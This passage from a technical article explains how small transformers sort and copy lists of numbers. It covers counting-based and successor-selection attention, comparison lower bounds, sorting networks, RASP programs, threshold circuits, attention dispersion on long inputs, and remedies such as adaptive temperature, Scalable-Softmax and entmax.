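Other transformers that count also use a fixed reference. In *Counting in Small Transformers* (2024), models trained to report how often each token occurs reached close to 100% accuracy when they had a start token and large enough vectors. The start token's attention score can carry information about the count. *Counting Like Transformers* (2024) translates a logic with counting into transformer weights. Its attention layers also compute 1/(i + 1) at each position i, which is a single position's share of the average, and later steps can compare the averages with this value.

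Finally, the model's lines are only approximately straight and its attention only approximately equal. In the exact formula, the correct digit scores at least half a count higher than its neighbours, but small errors in ten contributions can add up to more than that. Counting sort adds whole numbers, so no such error can build up.

### A model that seems to mix two methods

Qi and Zhong's one-at-a-time model for digits with repeats did worse. Its average loss was 0.015 after about 9,000 batches, fifty times the all-at-once model's loss after 5,000. This surprised them because its task looks easier, since all its lists had ten digits and it could use what it had already written.

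The model's QK table seems to show two procedures. When the last output and the input digit are both between 0 and 4, attention is fairly equal, as in the counting method. When both are between 5 and 9, digits larger than the last output tend to get more attention, as in successor selection. Because of this split, Qi and Zhong suspect that the model mixes the two procedures, though they say they aren't fully sure.

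They tentatively suggest that successor selection is easier to start learning but harder to get right when values repeat. A one-at-a-time model can start with it and then get stuck partway to the better method. The all-at-once model can't start this way, so it learns to count. Successor selection doesn't have this drawback on lists without repeats, where both kinds of solution that Gatmiry and colleagues found pick out the next number.

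Qi and Zhong's evidence comes from tracking the QK table during training, where the pattern of successor selection appeared early. The model then began to shift toward equal attention, but the shift largely succeeded only in the rows for the smallest digits.

The model improved when it was trained with a query vector that couldn't depend on the last output. Its loss fell to about 0.0003, and it sorted every test list correctly. The bent lines from the all-at-once model appeared again, and the marker between the input and the output now performed part of the start marker's function.

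The second experiment is the stronger evidence because Qi and Zhong changed one thing and the problem disappeared. It is good evidence that access to the last output caused the problem, but weaker evidence that the original model mixes two methods. That claim still depends on how one interprets the QK table.

The size of the model also matters. Qi and Zhong clipped each prediction's loss at 0.02, which removed the incentive to perfect predictions that were already good. This raised accuracy on random lists from 98.6% to 99.5%. When they increased the size of the model's vectors from 56 entries to 300, accuracy was about 99.9% without clipping, and they found no errors with clipping. So a one-at-a-time model can learn to sort lists with repeats, but a very small one has difficulty.

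### Sorting by optimization, with weights set by hand

The counting method finds each sorted item as the peak of a function, which a single attention layer can compute for ten digits. *In-Context Learning for Discrete Optimal Transport* (Daneshmand, 2026) also treats sorting as an optimization problem, but its transformer handles arbitrary real numbers and improves the solution gradually over many layers. Daneshmand set the weights by hand, not by training, to prove that such weights exist.

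Optimal transport means matching one set of points with another so that a chosen quantity, summed over the pairs, is as small as possible. To sort a list, one matches its numbers with increasing targets, one for each place, and minimizes the total squared distance. Matching 3 and 8 with the targets 1 and 2 in order gives 4 + 36 = 40, while matching them the other way round gives 1 + 49 = 50. In general, crossing two pairs adds twice the gap between the numbers times the gap between the targets, so the sorted matching always has the smallest total.

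A matching is all or nothing, which leaves no room for small improvements. Daneshmand therefore allows each number to be split into shares among the places, and adds a term of strength λ that favours spreading the shares out. A small λ brings the best solution close to the exact matching. The share of number i in place j then has the form

```
exp((u_i + v_j − cost_ij) / λ − 1)
```

with one adjustable value u_i for each number and one adjustable value v_j for each place. This is e raised to the power of a score, the same operation that softmax uses, which is why attention can compute it.

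Each layer has two heads. The first adds up the shares of each number, then lowers u_i if the total is too high and raises it if the total is too low. The second does the same for each place, adjusting v_j. Together they carry out one step of gradient descent, which reduces an error through repeated small adjustments. The model stores the current values of u and v in extra columns of the input.

The guarantee covers lists of any length with the same model parameters. In Daneshmand's informal statement of the theorem, the attention weights at layer ℓ approximate the best shares with an error of order √n · e^(1/λ) / √ℓ. Halving this bound takes four times as many layers. The bound applies to the best shares *for a given λ*, which themselves only approximate the sorted order.

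Daneshmand (2024), in *Provable Optimal Transport with Transformers*, an earlier version of the work, gives an example with λ = 0.005, using the attention weights from layer 2,000 to combine the input numbers:

| | |
|---|---|
| Input | [0.5, 0.75, 0.25, 0.0] |
| Result | [0.018, 0.24, 0.50, 0.73] |
| Exact answer | [0.0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75] |

The same weights also sorted a list of eight numbers, with a largest error of 0.035. In both cases the results are in the right order, but most differ slightly from the input numbers because each is a blend of several of them.

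The guarantee doesn't explain why the example works so well. With λ = 0.005, the factor e^(1/λ) is e^200, or about 7 × 10^86, and dividing by the square root of 2,000 hardly reduces it. Daneshmand also notes that the number of layers in the analysis far exceeds the number of steps the best-known method for this problem needs, and leaves closing this gap as an open problem.

In a separate experiment, Daneshmand trained a 20-layer transformer on lists of seven numbers. It also gave good approximations for lists of eight and nine. Its attention weights moved closer to the correct matching from layer to layer, as they do in the hand-built version. This suggests that the trained model also works by gradual improvement, but many iterative methods would produce the same pattern. Daneshmand leaves the question of whether training tends toward the hand-set weights to later research.

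## How can sorting fit into a fixed number of layers?

A one-layer transformer applies the same short chain of operations to every list, whether the list has 10 numbers or 100. Any sort that works by comparing items needs more comparisons as lists get longer, about n log n for n items. A fixed number of layers is compatible with this requirement because it limits only how many steps can run one after another, not the total number of comparisons.

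### Why comparison sorts need about n log n comparisons

Three different numbers can arrive in six orders, and a sorting program has to rearrange each order differently. If the program can get information about the list only by comparing two items at a time, two comparisons have four possible combinations of results, so at least two of the six orders produce the same results. The program would rearrange those two orders in the same way and get one of them wrong, so it needs a third comparison for some lists.

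In general, n different items have n! = 1 × 2 × ... × n possible orders, and c comparisons have at most 2^c combinations of answers. A program that is always correct therefore needs

```
2^c ≥ n!     or     c ≥ log2(n!)
```

For ten items, n! is 3,628,800 and its base-2 logarithm is about 21.8, so every comparison sort needs at least 22 comparisons for some lists of ten. The best method never needs more than 22, while selection sort always makes 45. For long lists, log2(n!) is close to n log2(n) − 1.44n, which explains the usual shorthand "n log n". Sorting a thousand items takes at least 8,530 comparisons in the worst case.

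The proof assumes that the program gets one yes-or-no answer at a time. The limit doesn't apply to counting sort, and it need not apply to a transformer either. An attention score is a graded number computed from two tokens, so it can carry more information than a yes or a no. Even if each score counted as only one comparison, the models would still meet the limit, because they compute far more than 22 scores.

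### The accounting for ten numbers

In an all-at-once sorter, each of the ten positions computes a score for all ten, so each head computes 100 scores, not counting the markers. No score within a layer depends on another, so a chip with enough parallel units can compute them all at the same time. A list of 100 numbers requires 10,000 scores per head but still only one pass.

A one-at-a-time sorter scores every token in view on each pass. Over ten passes, this makes 11 + 12 + ... + 20 = 155 scores per head, assuming the surrounding program saves the keys and values from earlier passes. The input positions compute another 55 scores among themselves, but these don't affect the predictions of a one-layer model. If the program started over on each pass, the total would rise to 1,320.

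| | Total for 10 numbers | Total for 1,000 numbers | What has to happen in sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower bound for comparison sorts | 22 comparisons | 8,530 comparisons | The bound doesn't cover this |
| Selection sort | 45 comparisons | 499,500 comparisons | Every comparison, as usually written |
| All-at-once head | 100 scores | 1,000,000 scores | One pass |
| One-at-a-time head | 155 scores | 1,500,500 scores | One pass for each number |

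The units aren't equal, since a score multiplies two vectors entry by entry and so costs more than a single comparison.

A model that outputs one number at a time does only part of the sorting within its fixed layers. Each pass uses successor selection to find the next number, and a loop outside the model repeats this until the list is complete. The passes can't run in parallel because each one needs the previous output, so sorting a thousand numbers takes a thousand passes, however many processors are available.

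The all-at-once models have no such loop. They need some way to sort the whole list in a constant number of parallel steps.

### Sorting networks

Engineers have long designed sorts for parallel hardware. A sorting network is a fixed plan of comparisons, each of which looks at two places in the list and swaps their items if they are in the wrong order. Comparisons that involve different places can happen in the same round. Four items need five comparisons in three rounds:

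```
start                                     8 3 5 1
round 1: places 1 and 3, places 2 and 4   5 1 8 3
round 2: places 1 and 2, places 3 and 4   1 5 3 8
round 3: places 2 and 3                   1 3 5 8
```

The plan is the same for every list of four. As in a transformer, the results of earlier comparisons never affect which places the network compares next, so it needs a few more comparisons than a program that can use those results. For ten items, the smallest possible network has 29 comparisons, whereas such a program needs 22. The fastest possible network sorts ten items in seven rounds.

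*An O(n log n) sorting network* (Ajtai, Komlós and Szemerédi, 1983) describes a network with size proportional to n log n and a number of rounds proportional to log n. The network repeatedly splits the items into a lower and an upper half. Each split is only almost correct, but it takes a constant number of rounds, whereas an exact split takes at least log n. The network has little practical use because its constant factors are very large, but its total work grows at the same rate as the comparison bound.

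Any network of this kind, even this one, needs more rounds for longer lists. After one round, the item in any place can depend on at most two inputs, after two rounds on four, and after three rounds on eight. The smallest item could start anywhere, so the first place has to depend on all ten inputs, which takes at least four rounds. An attention head doesn't have this limit because it can combine information from every position in one step.

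Without the limit of two items at a time, a program could make all its comparisons in a single round, but it would have to compare every pair. Suppose it left out one pair, and those two items were neighbours in the sorted order. Every other item would be larger than both or smaller than both, so no other comparison would show which of the two comes first. Sorting ten items in one round therefore takes all 45 comparisons. The program can then turn the 45 answers into places by counting.

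### A sort written for transformers

Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2021), in *Thinking Like Transformers*, introduced RASP and used it to write such a sort by hand. The language has two main operations for moving information between positions. `select` marks, for each position, the positions that meet some condition, and `aggregate` takes the average of the values at the marked positions. Together they describe an attention head that gives equal weight to some tokens and none to the rest. With shorter notation and new variable names, the program is:

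```
before = select(smaller value, or equal value and earlier position)
rank   = selector_width(before)
source = select(rank of the item == this position)
output = aggregate(source, tokens)
```

The first line compares all pairs of items and marks, for each item, the ones that should come before it. Equal items keep their original order. The second line counts the marks to get each item's rank. In the last two lines, each output position finds the item whose rank matches its own number and copies it.

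This is comparison counting with a tie-breaking rule that gives every item its own rank. The textbook proof therefore applies to the RASP program, but only if the arithmetic is exact.

Like Qi and Zhong's all-at-once model, the program relies on a start marker to get counts from averages. Every position attends to the start marker in addition to the items it has marked. The head reads a 1 from the start marker and a 0 from everything else. If a position has marked w items, the average is 1/(w + 1), and the MLP can recover w by taking the reciprocal and subtracting 1. For the list [8, 3, 5, 3], this gives:

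| Item | Items that go before it | Average | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 3, 5, 3 | 1/4 | 3 |
| First 3 | None | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 3, 3 | 1/3 | 2 |
| Second 3 | First 3 | 1/2 | 1 |

Position 0 then copies the first 3, position 1 the second 3, position 2 the 5 and position 3 the 8. With a start marker, every place shifts by one because the marker takes up position 0. Without one, the program can use the first list item instead, but it needs another head to check whether that item should count.

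The program fits into two layers with one head each. The head in layer 1 compares and counts, the MLP after it works out the ranks, and the head in layer 2 moves the items. The two heads can't share a layer, because the second needs the ranks to decide where to attend. The program is the same for every list length, so two layers are enough for a list of any size, provided the model can carry out every step exactly.

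### Circuits that can count

Theorists have studied the same question for circuits made of logic gates. Each gate can have any number of inputs, and a circuit's depth is the number of gates in its longest chain, where each gate needs the output of the one before it. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (2025) defines TC0 as the class of yes-or-no problems that have a circuit for each input length, with the number of gates growing no faster than some fixed power of the length and the depth staying below a constant. The gates are AND, OR, NOT and majority, which outputs 1 if more than half of its inputs are 1. A single program with very little memory must also be able to write out the circuit for any length. FTC0 is the corresponding class for problems whose answer is longer than one bit, and Gatmiry and colleagues note that it includes sorting.

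To see why, we can build comparison counting from these gates:

1. For each pair of items, work out which goes first. In binary, x is smaller than y if x has a 0 and y a 1 in some place and all higher places match. AND, OR and NOT gates can check every place at once.
2. For each item, work out whether at least k others go before it, for every k. A majority gate can do this with some extra inputs fixed at 0 or 1. With nine other items and six inputs fixed at 1, more than half of the fifteen inputs are 1 exactly when at least two of the nine are.
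3. An item has rank k if at least k others go before it but not k + 1. For each place in the output, pass on the bits of the item with the matching rank.

Each step has a fixed depth, and the number of gates grows as a power of the input length.

Majority gates are essential for sorting in a fixed number of layers. Sorting the bits 1, 0, 1, 1 gives 0, 1, 1, 1, and the place where the 1s begin shows how many there are. A circuit that can sort can therefore tell whether the number of 1s is odd or even. Theorists have proved that circuits with only AND, OR and NOT gates can't tell odd from even in constant depth unless the number of gates grows faster than any power of the input length.

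In *Constant Depth Reducibility*, Chandra, Stockmeyer and Vishkin (1984) showed how to use AND, OR and NOT gates to convert problems such as sorting, parity (odd or even) and multiplication into one another in constant depth. Later papers credit them with showing that circuits with majority gates can sort n numbers of n bits each in constant depth. In *Neural computation of arithmetic functions*, Siu and Bruck reduced the depth to five layers of threshold gates, which compare a weighted sum of their inputs with a fixed number. Later work reduced it to three layers and proved that fewer are not enough.

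These are layers of a circuit, not a transformer, but the two kinds of model are closely related. Huang and colleagues cite Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), who showed that if the precision of a transformer's numbers grows with the logarithm of the input length, whatever it computes in one pass can be written in a logic with a quantifier for "most positions". This logic describes the same problems as a strict version of TC0. So some problems probably don't fit into a fixed number of layers, but sorting isn't one of them.

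Whether a computation has "constant depth" depends partly on how steps are counted. In the theory, a gate with 1,000 inputs counts as one step, whereas a chip that adds numbers in pairs needs ten rounds to add up 1,000 of them. The sums inside an attention head also take longer for longer lists, but this extra work happens within a layer and doesn't require more layers.

### The costs of a fixed depth

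The main drawback is that the amount of computation grows with the square of the list's length. For 1,000 numbers, an all-at-once head computes a million scores, more than a hundred times the minimum number of comparisons needed to sort them. The RASP sort has two heads, so it computes two million.

Many researchers have tried to reduce the computation transformers need by letting each position attend to only some of the others. By itself, the comparison bound rules out only heads whose number of scores grows more slowly than n log n, and only if they learn about the list through comparisons. Weiss and colleagues use it to argue that limiting a head to about n log n scores causes a real loss of expressive power, but the bound doesn't establish this. For the RASP sort in particular, a better reason to keep all the scores is that it makes all its comparisons in one round, so it needs every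 pair.

A transformer also does the same work for an easy list as for a hard one. Insertion sort needs only nine comparisons for ten numbers that are already in order, but 45 if they are in reverse order. An all-at-once head computes 100 scores in both cases. RASP reflects this by having no loops whose length depends on the input. Selection sort and sorting networks don't save any work on nearly sorted lists either, so transformers differ from only some textbook sorts in this respect.

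The RASP sort also needs more numerical precision as the list gets longer. Ranks 8 and 9 correspond to averages of 1/9 and 1/10, which differ by about 0.011. Ranks 998 and 999 correspond to 1/999 and 1/1,000, which differ by only about 0.000001. A rounding error that is harmless in a list of ten numbers could put items in the wrong places in a list of a thousand. Each time the list doubles in length, the smallest difference shrinks to about a quarter, which takes two more binary digits after the point to represent.

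Siu and Bruck's circuits have a similar requirement, since their weights need a number of bits proportional to log n. This number grows slowly, whereas earlier circuits needed about n bits per weight. But a trained transformer uses the same weights and number format for every list, so beyond some length its precision is too low. Weiss and colleagues also point out that a real transformer needs sufficiently stable vectors for its tokens and positions. The second head in their program has to match each rank with exactly one position, which becomes harder as the number of positions grows. Softmax causes further problems on long lists because it can't exclude an item completely.

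Larger vectors can also make up for having fewer layers. According to Gatmiry and colleagues, a single layer is in theory enough for sorting if the model's vectors are large enough. The RASP program needs a second layer but doesn't specify how many entries the vectors should have.

### What training finds

All these results show that suitable weights exist, but they don't show that training will find them. As Huang and colleagues point out, proving that transformers can carry out RASP programs doesn't show that trained models do so.

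Weiss and colleagues tested how well the RASP sort predicts the model size needed to learn sorting. They trained transformers on 50,000 lists of up to 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 100. With two layers and one head per layer, as in the program, average accuracy was 99.8%. With one layer it was 99.0%, and it rose to 99.9% when that layer had two heads and vectors twice as large. So the program's two layers were sufficient but not necessary. Reversing a list also takes two layers in RASP, but for that task removing a layer from the transformer reduced average accuracy from 99.9% to 23.1%.

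The one-layer sorters spread their attention fairly evenly over the list, which doesn't fit a head that selects only the smaller items. Weiss and colleagues think the limited vocabulary let these models learn something like bucket sort. Evenly spread attention is enough to give every position the count of each token, and each position can then compute its own output from these counts. This would make the models similar to Qi and Zhong's all-at-once model, but the evidence is weaker because it comes from attention patterns rather than a study of the weights.

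In another experiment, the researchers added a loss penalty for attention weights that differed from those in the RASP program. The resulting two-layer model got 99.0% of output tokens right on lists drawn from 52 symbols, and its attention patterns looked like the program's. Training can therefore reach something close to comparison counting if the loss directly rewards it. When Gatmiry and colleagues trained two-layer models with the ordinary loss, some came to depend on the second attention layer, while others sorted lists of the training length just as well without it.

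## How exact are the comparisons a model makes?

Selection sort gets the same result when it compares 3 with 5 as when it compares 3 with 500, because it only checks which number is smaller, whereas an attention score varies with both numbers. After writing 3, a model that uses successor selection may give 5 and 500 very different scores but 5 and 6 nearly the same score, and it has no separate step to determine whether 5 or 6 is smaller.

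A model can therefore rank the numbers correctly and still make an error if the right number leads by too small a margin and no later part of the network compensates for this.

### Right answers from misdirected attention

Suppose a sorted list contains 20, 21 and 22, and the model has just written 20. It should now attend to 21. McDougall reports in his published solution that when three values are this close together, his puzzle model often attends most to the largest, here 22, but still predicts 21. He credits Vlad K, who submitted the best entry, with finding out how.

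The OV circuit makes the correction. Attention to a number raises that number's own logit the most, but it also slightly raises the logits of numbers just below it and slightly lowers those of numbers just above it. For example, attention to 22 slightly raises the logit of 21, and attention to 21 slightly lowers the logit of 22.

Invented numbers show the effect. Let full attention to a number add 10 to its own logit, 4 to the logit of the number below and −4 to the logit of the number above. If 45% of the attention goes to 21 and 55% to 22, the logits are:

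| Logit for | 20 | 21 | 22 | 23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From attention to 21 | 1.8 | 4.5 | −1.8 | 0 |
| From attention to 22 | 0 | 2.2 | 5.5 | −2.2 |
| Total | 1.8 | **6.7** | 3.7 | −2.2 |

Without the effects on neighbours, 22 would win by 5.5 to 4.5. If a share p of the attention goes to 21 and the rest is misdirected to 22, the logit for 21 is 10p + 4(1 − p) and the logit for 22 is 10(1 − p) − 4p. The first is larger whenever p is above 0.3, so 21 wins as long as it gets more than 30% of the attention.

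The correction always shifts the prediction toward smaller numbers, which suits successor selection. Numbers up to the last output get low scores, so when attention goes to a wrong number, that number is usually too large. The correction only affects close neighbours, but those are the numbers that the scores separate least well.

Gatmiry and colleagues also found that two-layer models that sort with their first attention layer alone can predict the right number even when another number gets the most attention. At the training length of 16 numbers, about 3.6 tokens on average each received more than 4% of the attention. The researchers suspect that the MLPs and the final conversion to logits pick the right number from this small group.

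### How large a lead does the right number need?

Suppose the right item has n competitors, and each of them scores m lower. After softmax, every competitor counts e^(−m) times as much as the right item, whose weight is

```
weight = 1 / (1 + n · e^(−m))
```

The right item outweighs all its competitors together if e^m is larger than n, that is, if m is larger than the natural logarithm of n. Gatmiry and colleagues give the same condition for finding the minimum of a list in which the second-smallest value occurs n times.

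With a margin of 5, the weights are:

| Items in total | 16 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of the right item | 0.91 | 0.60 | 0.13 | 0.015 |
| Margin needed for a weight of one half | 2.7 | 4.6 | 6.9 | 9.2 |

*Scalable-Softmax Is Superior for Attention* (Nakanishi, 2025) illustrates the problem with the same margin, giving one item a score of 3 and every other item a score of −2. The required margin grows slowly, by about 0.7 each time the number of competitors doubles. But a trained model's margin comes from its weights, which don't change when the list is longer.

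In a real sorter, the competing numbers don't all have the same score. If the scores of larger numbers fall by 1 per step, each number in a consecutive run gets 0.37 times the weight of the one before it. The total weight of the run is never more than 1.58 times that of its first number, so the next number to be written keeps at least 63% of the attention that goes to larger numbers, however long the run is. But the numbers that the model has already written all have similar low scores, so their total weight grows with the list.

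A steeper slope would separate neighbours better. If scores dropped by 2.3 per step, the next number would keep 90% of this attention. But with a vocabulary of 150 numbers, the scores would have to span about 340 points to keep even the most distant larger number above the ones already written. A model with a smaller range of scores has to compromise between separating close numbers and handling wide gaps.

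### An early attempt to fix blurred attention

*Neural Execution Engines* (Yan, Swersky and colleagues, 2020) reports that a transformer trained to imitate selection sort had trouble with both numbers close in value and long lists. It was trained on lists of up to eight numbers between 0 and 255. At each step, the model received the unsorted list and the output so far, and had to produce the next number.

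The model often confused close numbers such as 53 and 54. In tests that included many such cases, it got 93% of numbers right on lists of eight. Changes to the architecture, including writing the numbers in binary, raised its accuracy to 99%. The original model's accuracy was below 10% for lists of 100 numbers, and the improved model also got much worse on lists longer than those it was trained on. Plots of the attention weights showed sharp dots for roughly the first eight outputs and a blur after that, where the model often wrote the same number over and over.

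As a remedy, Yan and colleagues added a mask, a list of positions that the model must ignore. Each time the model outputs a number, it also outputs a pointer to that number's position in the input, and a small extra network adds the position to the mask. With the mask, a model trained on lists of up to eight numbers made no errors in tests on lists of up to 100.

The mask restores part of selection sort, in which each search starts after the items already in place. It is also an exact test, because a position is either blocked or not, and a blocked position gets no attention. Since it blocks positions rather than values, it can also handle repeated numbers. Yan and colleagues attribute the improvement to the model no longer having to determine where to look and what to compute at the same time, which lets it learn larger scores and sharper attention.

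But the mask blocks nothing at the first step, so the smallest of 100 numbers still has to stand out against 99 others. The mask leaves fewer numbers to compare at later steps, but the required margin still grows with the length of the list.

### Why attention has to spread out

Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, proved that every attention weight in a standard transformer must shrink toward zero as the input grows, which they call dispersion. The proof consists of a lemma about softmax and a theorem about transformers.

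The lemma assumes that all scores lie between two fixed limits, however many items there are. Let δ be the distance between the limits. Let θ be the temperature, a positive number by which softmax divides every score before it raises e to that power. (In the examples so far, θ was 1.) The weight of each of the n items then satisfies

```
(1/n) · e^(−δ/θ)  ≤  weight  ≤  (1/n) · e^(δ/θ)
```

The upper bound comes from giving the item in question the highest possible score and every term in the total the lowest. The lower bound comes from doing the reverse. Both bounds are proportional to 1/n, so doubling the length of the list halves the upper bound on any item's weight.

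The theorem shows that such limits exist in a transformer with a finite vocabulary, continuous MLPs, softmax attention and a temperature above zero:

1. A finite vocabulary provides only finitely many starting vectors, so they all lie within a bounded region.
2. A continuous MLP turns a bounded region of this kind into another bounded region.
3. An attention layer computes weighted averages of value vectors. An average can't be more extreme than the vectors that go into it, no matter how many there are.
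4. After any number of layers, the queries and keys are therefore still bounded. So are the scores, which are products of the two, and the lemma applies.

Dispersion leads to wrong answers once a weight is too small for the computer's number format. For example, a one-head model might have to report the largest number in a list of 8s with a single 9. If the list is long enough, the weight of the 9 is indistinguishable from zero, and the head produces the same result as for a list of only 8s. The model then gives the same answer for both lists, which is wrong for at least one of them. Selection sort would find the 9 in a list of any length.

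The length needed depends on δ, the spread between the highest and lowest scores. Veličković and colleagues measured this spread in two versions of Gemma, a Google language model, on a code file of about 4,000 tokens. In the smaller model, it ranged from 2.28 to 14.78 across heads and averaged 5.69. In the larger one, it ranged from 0.09 to 32.74 and averaged 5.82.

With a spread of 5.69, no token among 4,000 can have a weight above 7%, even if all the others have the lowest score. With a spread of 14.78, the maximum weight is above 99%, and it doesn't fall to one half until there are about 2.6 million tokens. The theorem applies to both heads, but at this length it has practical consequences only for the one with the smaller spread.

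Training also puts little pressure on the model to increase the margin beyond what it needs. For 16 items, raising the margin from 5 to 10 only increases the top item's attention weight from 0.91 to 0.999. Veličković and colleagues prove that a large spread in scores requires large model weights or large vectors, and note that the pressure to lower the other scores further may disappear once attention is sharp.

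### Finding the maximum of a growing set

To observe dispersion directly, Veličković and colleagues trained a model with a single attention head on sets of 5 to 16 items. Each item had a random value between 0 and 1 and belonged to one of ten classes. The model had to predict the class of the item with the highest value.

The model was right 98.6% of the time on sets of 16 items. Without further training, its accuracy fell to 89.7% for 128 items, 53.8% for 1,024 and 12.4% for 16,384, close to the 10% expected from guessing. Its attention weights were concentrated on the largest item in small sets but spread out as the sets grew.

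Dispersion probably isn't the only cause of this decline. The values always came from the same range, so they were closer together in larger sets. The gap between the two highest values averages about 0.06 in a set of 16 but only 0.001 in a set of 1,024. The model therefore had to make much finer comparisons as well as handle more items. Veličković and colleagues found that a wrong item sometimes got the highest score, and sharper attention would only reinforce that error. For this reason, they advise against setting a trained model's temperature to zero, which would put all the attention on the highest-scoring item.

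### What dispersion doesn't rule out

With a margin of 5 and 1,000 items, the right item has an attention weight of only 0.13, but this is still 148 times the weight of any other item. If the OV circuit copies each token to its own logit and all the items are different, the model still easily picks the right one. But if the other 999 items all have the same value, their weights add up to 0.87, and the model predicts that value instead. Blurred attention is therefore much more likely to cause errors in lists with many repeats.

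The theorem also has little bearing on models that sort lists without repeats, because it requires lists to grow without limit, and a list without repeats can't be longer than its finite vocabulary. Huang and colleagues' model had a vocabulary of only 150 numbers, so it never had many more than 300 tokens in view, counting both the list and the output. A margin of 8 over 300 competitors gives a weight of 0.91, so a fixed margin can be enough for every list such a model could receive.

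Later layers can sharpen a blurred result, as the MLP does in Huang and colleagues' model. Veličković and colleagues acknowledge that later transformations can increase the spread of scores again, because residual connections preserve each token's own vector alongside the blurred average. This can delay dispersion in later layers, but the theorem still applies to those layers.

Gatmiry and colleagues describe another way to delay it. In some of their two-layer sorters, the first layer seems to give the second an upper limit for the next number, so the second layer mainly chooses among the numbers below that limit. This seems to reduce competition mainly at medium-sized gaps. The pattern breaks down when the next number is very close to the last one, as it often is on the longest lists.

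### Changing the temperature

The theorem assumes a fixed temperature, so one response is to lower the temperature when attention is too spread out. Halving the temperature has the same effect as doubling every score, so a margin of 5 acts like a margin of 10, and the weight on the right item among 1,000 rises from 0.13 to 0.96.

Veličković and colleagues' *adaptive temperature* method uses the entropy of the attention weights to determine when to lower the temperature. Entropy is 0 if one item has all the weight, and it reaches its maximum, log n, if all n items share the weight equally. The method first computes the attention weights and measures their entropy. If the entropy is above 0.5, it uses a formula to convert the entropy into a new temperature of at most 1, then computes the weights again.

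The formula comes from examples in which the largest item did not have the highest score. For each example, the researchers tried temperatures from 0 to 10 and recorded the one that gave the largest item the most weight. They fitted a curve to these temperatures. The resulting formula keeps attention from becoming so sharp that it excludes the largest item when the model mistakenly ranks it second.

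The test, which required no retraining, produced statistically significant but small gains in maximum-finding. Accuracy rose from 53.8% to 57.7% for 1,024 items, the largest improvement at any size, and from 12.4% to 14.0% for 16,384 items.

Veličković and colleagues also trained Gemma 2B further on thirty textbook algorithms written out as text, with and without adaptive temperature. The version with adaptive temperature did better on nearly all of them, but the exceptions included two sorting methods, heapsort and bubble sort. The researchers suggest that these tasks may take up more of the model's input than the temperature formula was designed for. They call adaptive temperature ad hoc and say that their theorem still applies to it.

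Nakanishi's Scalable-Softmax ties the temperature to the input length n by multiplying every score by s · log n, where s is learned in training. A margin of m becomes s · m · log n. The right item gets most of the weight on long lists if this exceeds log n, which happens when m is larger than 1/s. With Nakanishi's example value of s = 0.43, this threshold is about 2.3 at any length. A margin of 5 then gives the right item a weight of 0.96 among 16 items and more than 0.999 among 1,000.

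The logarithm came from an experiment in which Nakanishi trained a language model with a separate adjustable factor for every input length up to 1,024. The learned factors closely followed a logarithmic curve. *TabICLv2* (2026), a paper on models for tables of data, cites a theoretical analysis in which Chen and colleagues (2025) found log n scaling necessary to keep attention sharp. *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) names dispersion as the cause of failures to find documents in inputs of a million tokens, and tries the same scaling as a remedy.

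### Replacing softmax

Another option is to let attention weights be exactly zero. Vasylenko, Pitorro and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention*, replaced softmax with a function called entmax. In the version they tested, each weight is

```
weight = (score/2 − t)²     or 0 if score/2 is less than t
```

where t is whatever threshold makes the weights add up to 1. If one item scores at least 2 higher than all the others, it gets a weight of exactly 1. A million more low-scoring items would change nothing. This is the closest that any of these methods comes to the yes-or-no test in selection sort, although the scores still have to rank the items correctly.

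Vasylenko and colleagues trained two-layer transformers to sort lists of 64 tokens and tested them on longer ones. The table shows the percentage of lists that each kind of model sorted without any error:

| Type of attention | 64 tokens | 128 | 256 | 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Scalable-Softmax | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only the 32 highest scores | 100 | 92.5 | 0 | 0 |
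| Entmax | 100 | 99.3 | 57.8 | 0 |
| Entmax with adaptive scaling | 100 | 100 | 79.7 | 0 |

The last version also adjusts the scores to the length of the input, and each head learns its own adjustment. On sequences of 4,096 items, it also found the maximum more than 60% of the time, far more often than either softmax or adaptive temperature.

A model that scores zero on sorting may still get many tokens right, because a single wrong token makes the whole list count as a failure. A model that got each token right 95% of the time would sort only about one list of 128 in 700. Even so, dispersion alone can't easily explain these results. Scalable-Softmax counteracts dispersion directly but did no better than softmax. *DashAttention* (2026) classifies attention limited to a fixed number of top scores as free of dispersion, yet that method failed completely at 256 tokens. Entmax helped the most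 but also failed at 512 tokens.

Ordinary softmax doesn't always fail this early. Huang and colleagues' model used it and sorted every test list at up to three times its training length. The two experiments differ in several ways, including the use of position information, so we can't tell which difference explains the better result.

Sharper attention can also cause errors. In *SSA*, Naim, Bhar and colleagues (2025) trained transformers to judge whether every number in a sequence was positive. When a sequence contained a number far larger than those in training, such as 70, nearly all the attention went to it, and the models ignored the negative numbers elsewhere. Neither entmax nor a range of other temperatures gave a consistent improvement, so Naim and colleagues designed a function that grows more slowly than softmax's exponential.

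They didn't test sorting, and their models represented larger numbers with longer vectors, whereas a typical small sorter learns a separate vector for each number. But their task, like sorting by counting, requires the model to take every item into account. Qi and Zhong's all-at-once model has to attend to the items almost equally, and lowering the temperature would magnify any small differences between their scores. So a change that makes successor selection more exact could make counting less exact.

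## Does a model that copies a list step through it with an index?

The textbook copying loop keeps an index i, outputs item i and adds 1 to i. A transformer trained on lists without repeats can copy them without an index. It searches the input for the token it wrote last and outputs the token that follows. Unlike the loop, which uses only positions, this *content lookup* depends on which tokens are in the list. Both methods give the same copy when every token is different, but they can produce different outputs when tokens repeat.

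### A copying program without an index

Huang and colleagues trained a model with two layers and one head per layer to copy lists of up to 50 different numbers, in the same format as their sorting task. In everyday notation, the program they extracted from it does the following at each position:

```
1  label  = the token one position back
2  match  = the position whose label equals the current token
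3  next   = the token at that position
4  logits = next, plus a fixed bonus for EOS
```

The head in the first layer carries out line 1, and the head in the second layer carries out lines 2 and 3. Suppose the list is [8, 3, 5, 1] and the model has written 8 and 3:

| Position | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | BOS | 8 | 3 | 5 | 1 | SEP | 8 | 3 |
| Label | none | BOS | 8 | 3 | 5 | 1 | SEP | 8 |

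The current token is 3. Only position 3 has the label 3, and that position holds a 5, so the model writes 5. At the next step the current token is 5. Only position 4 has the label 5, and that position holds a 1, so the model writes 1.

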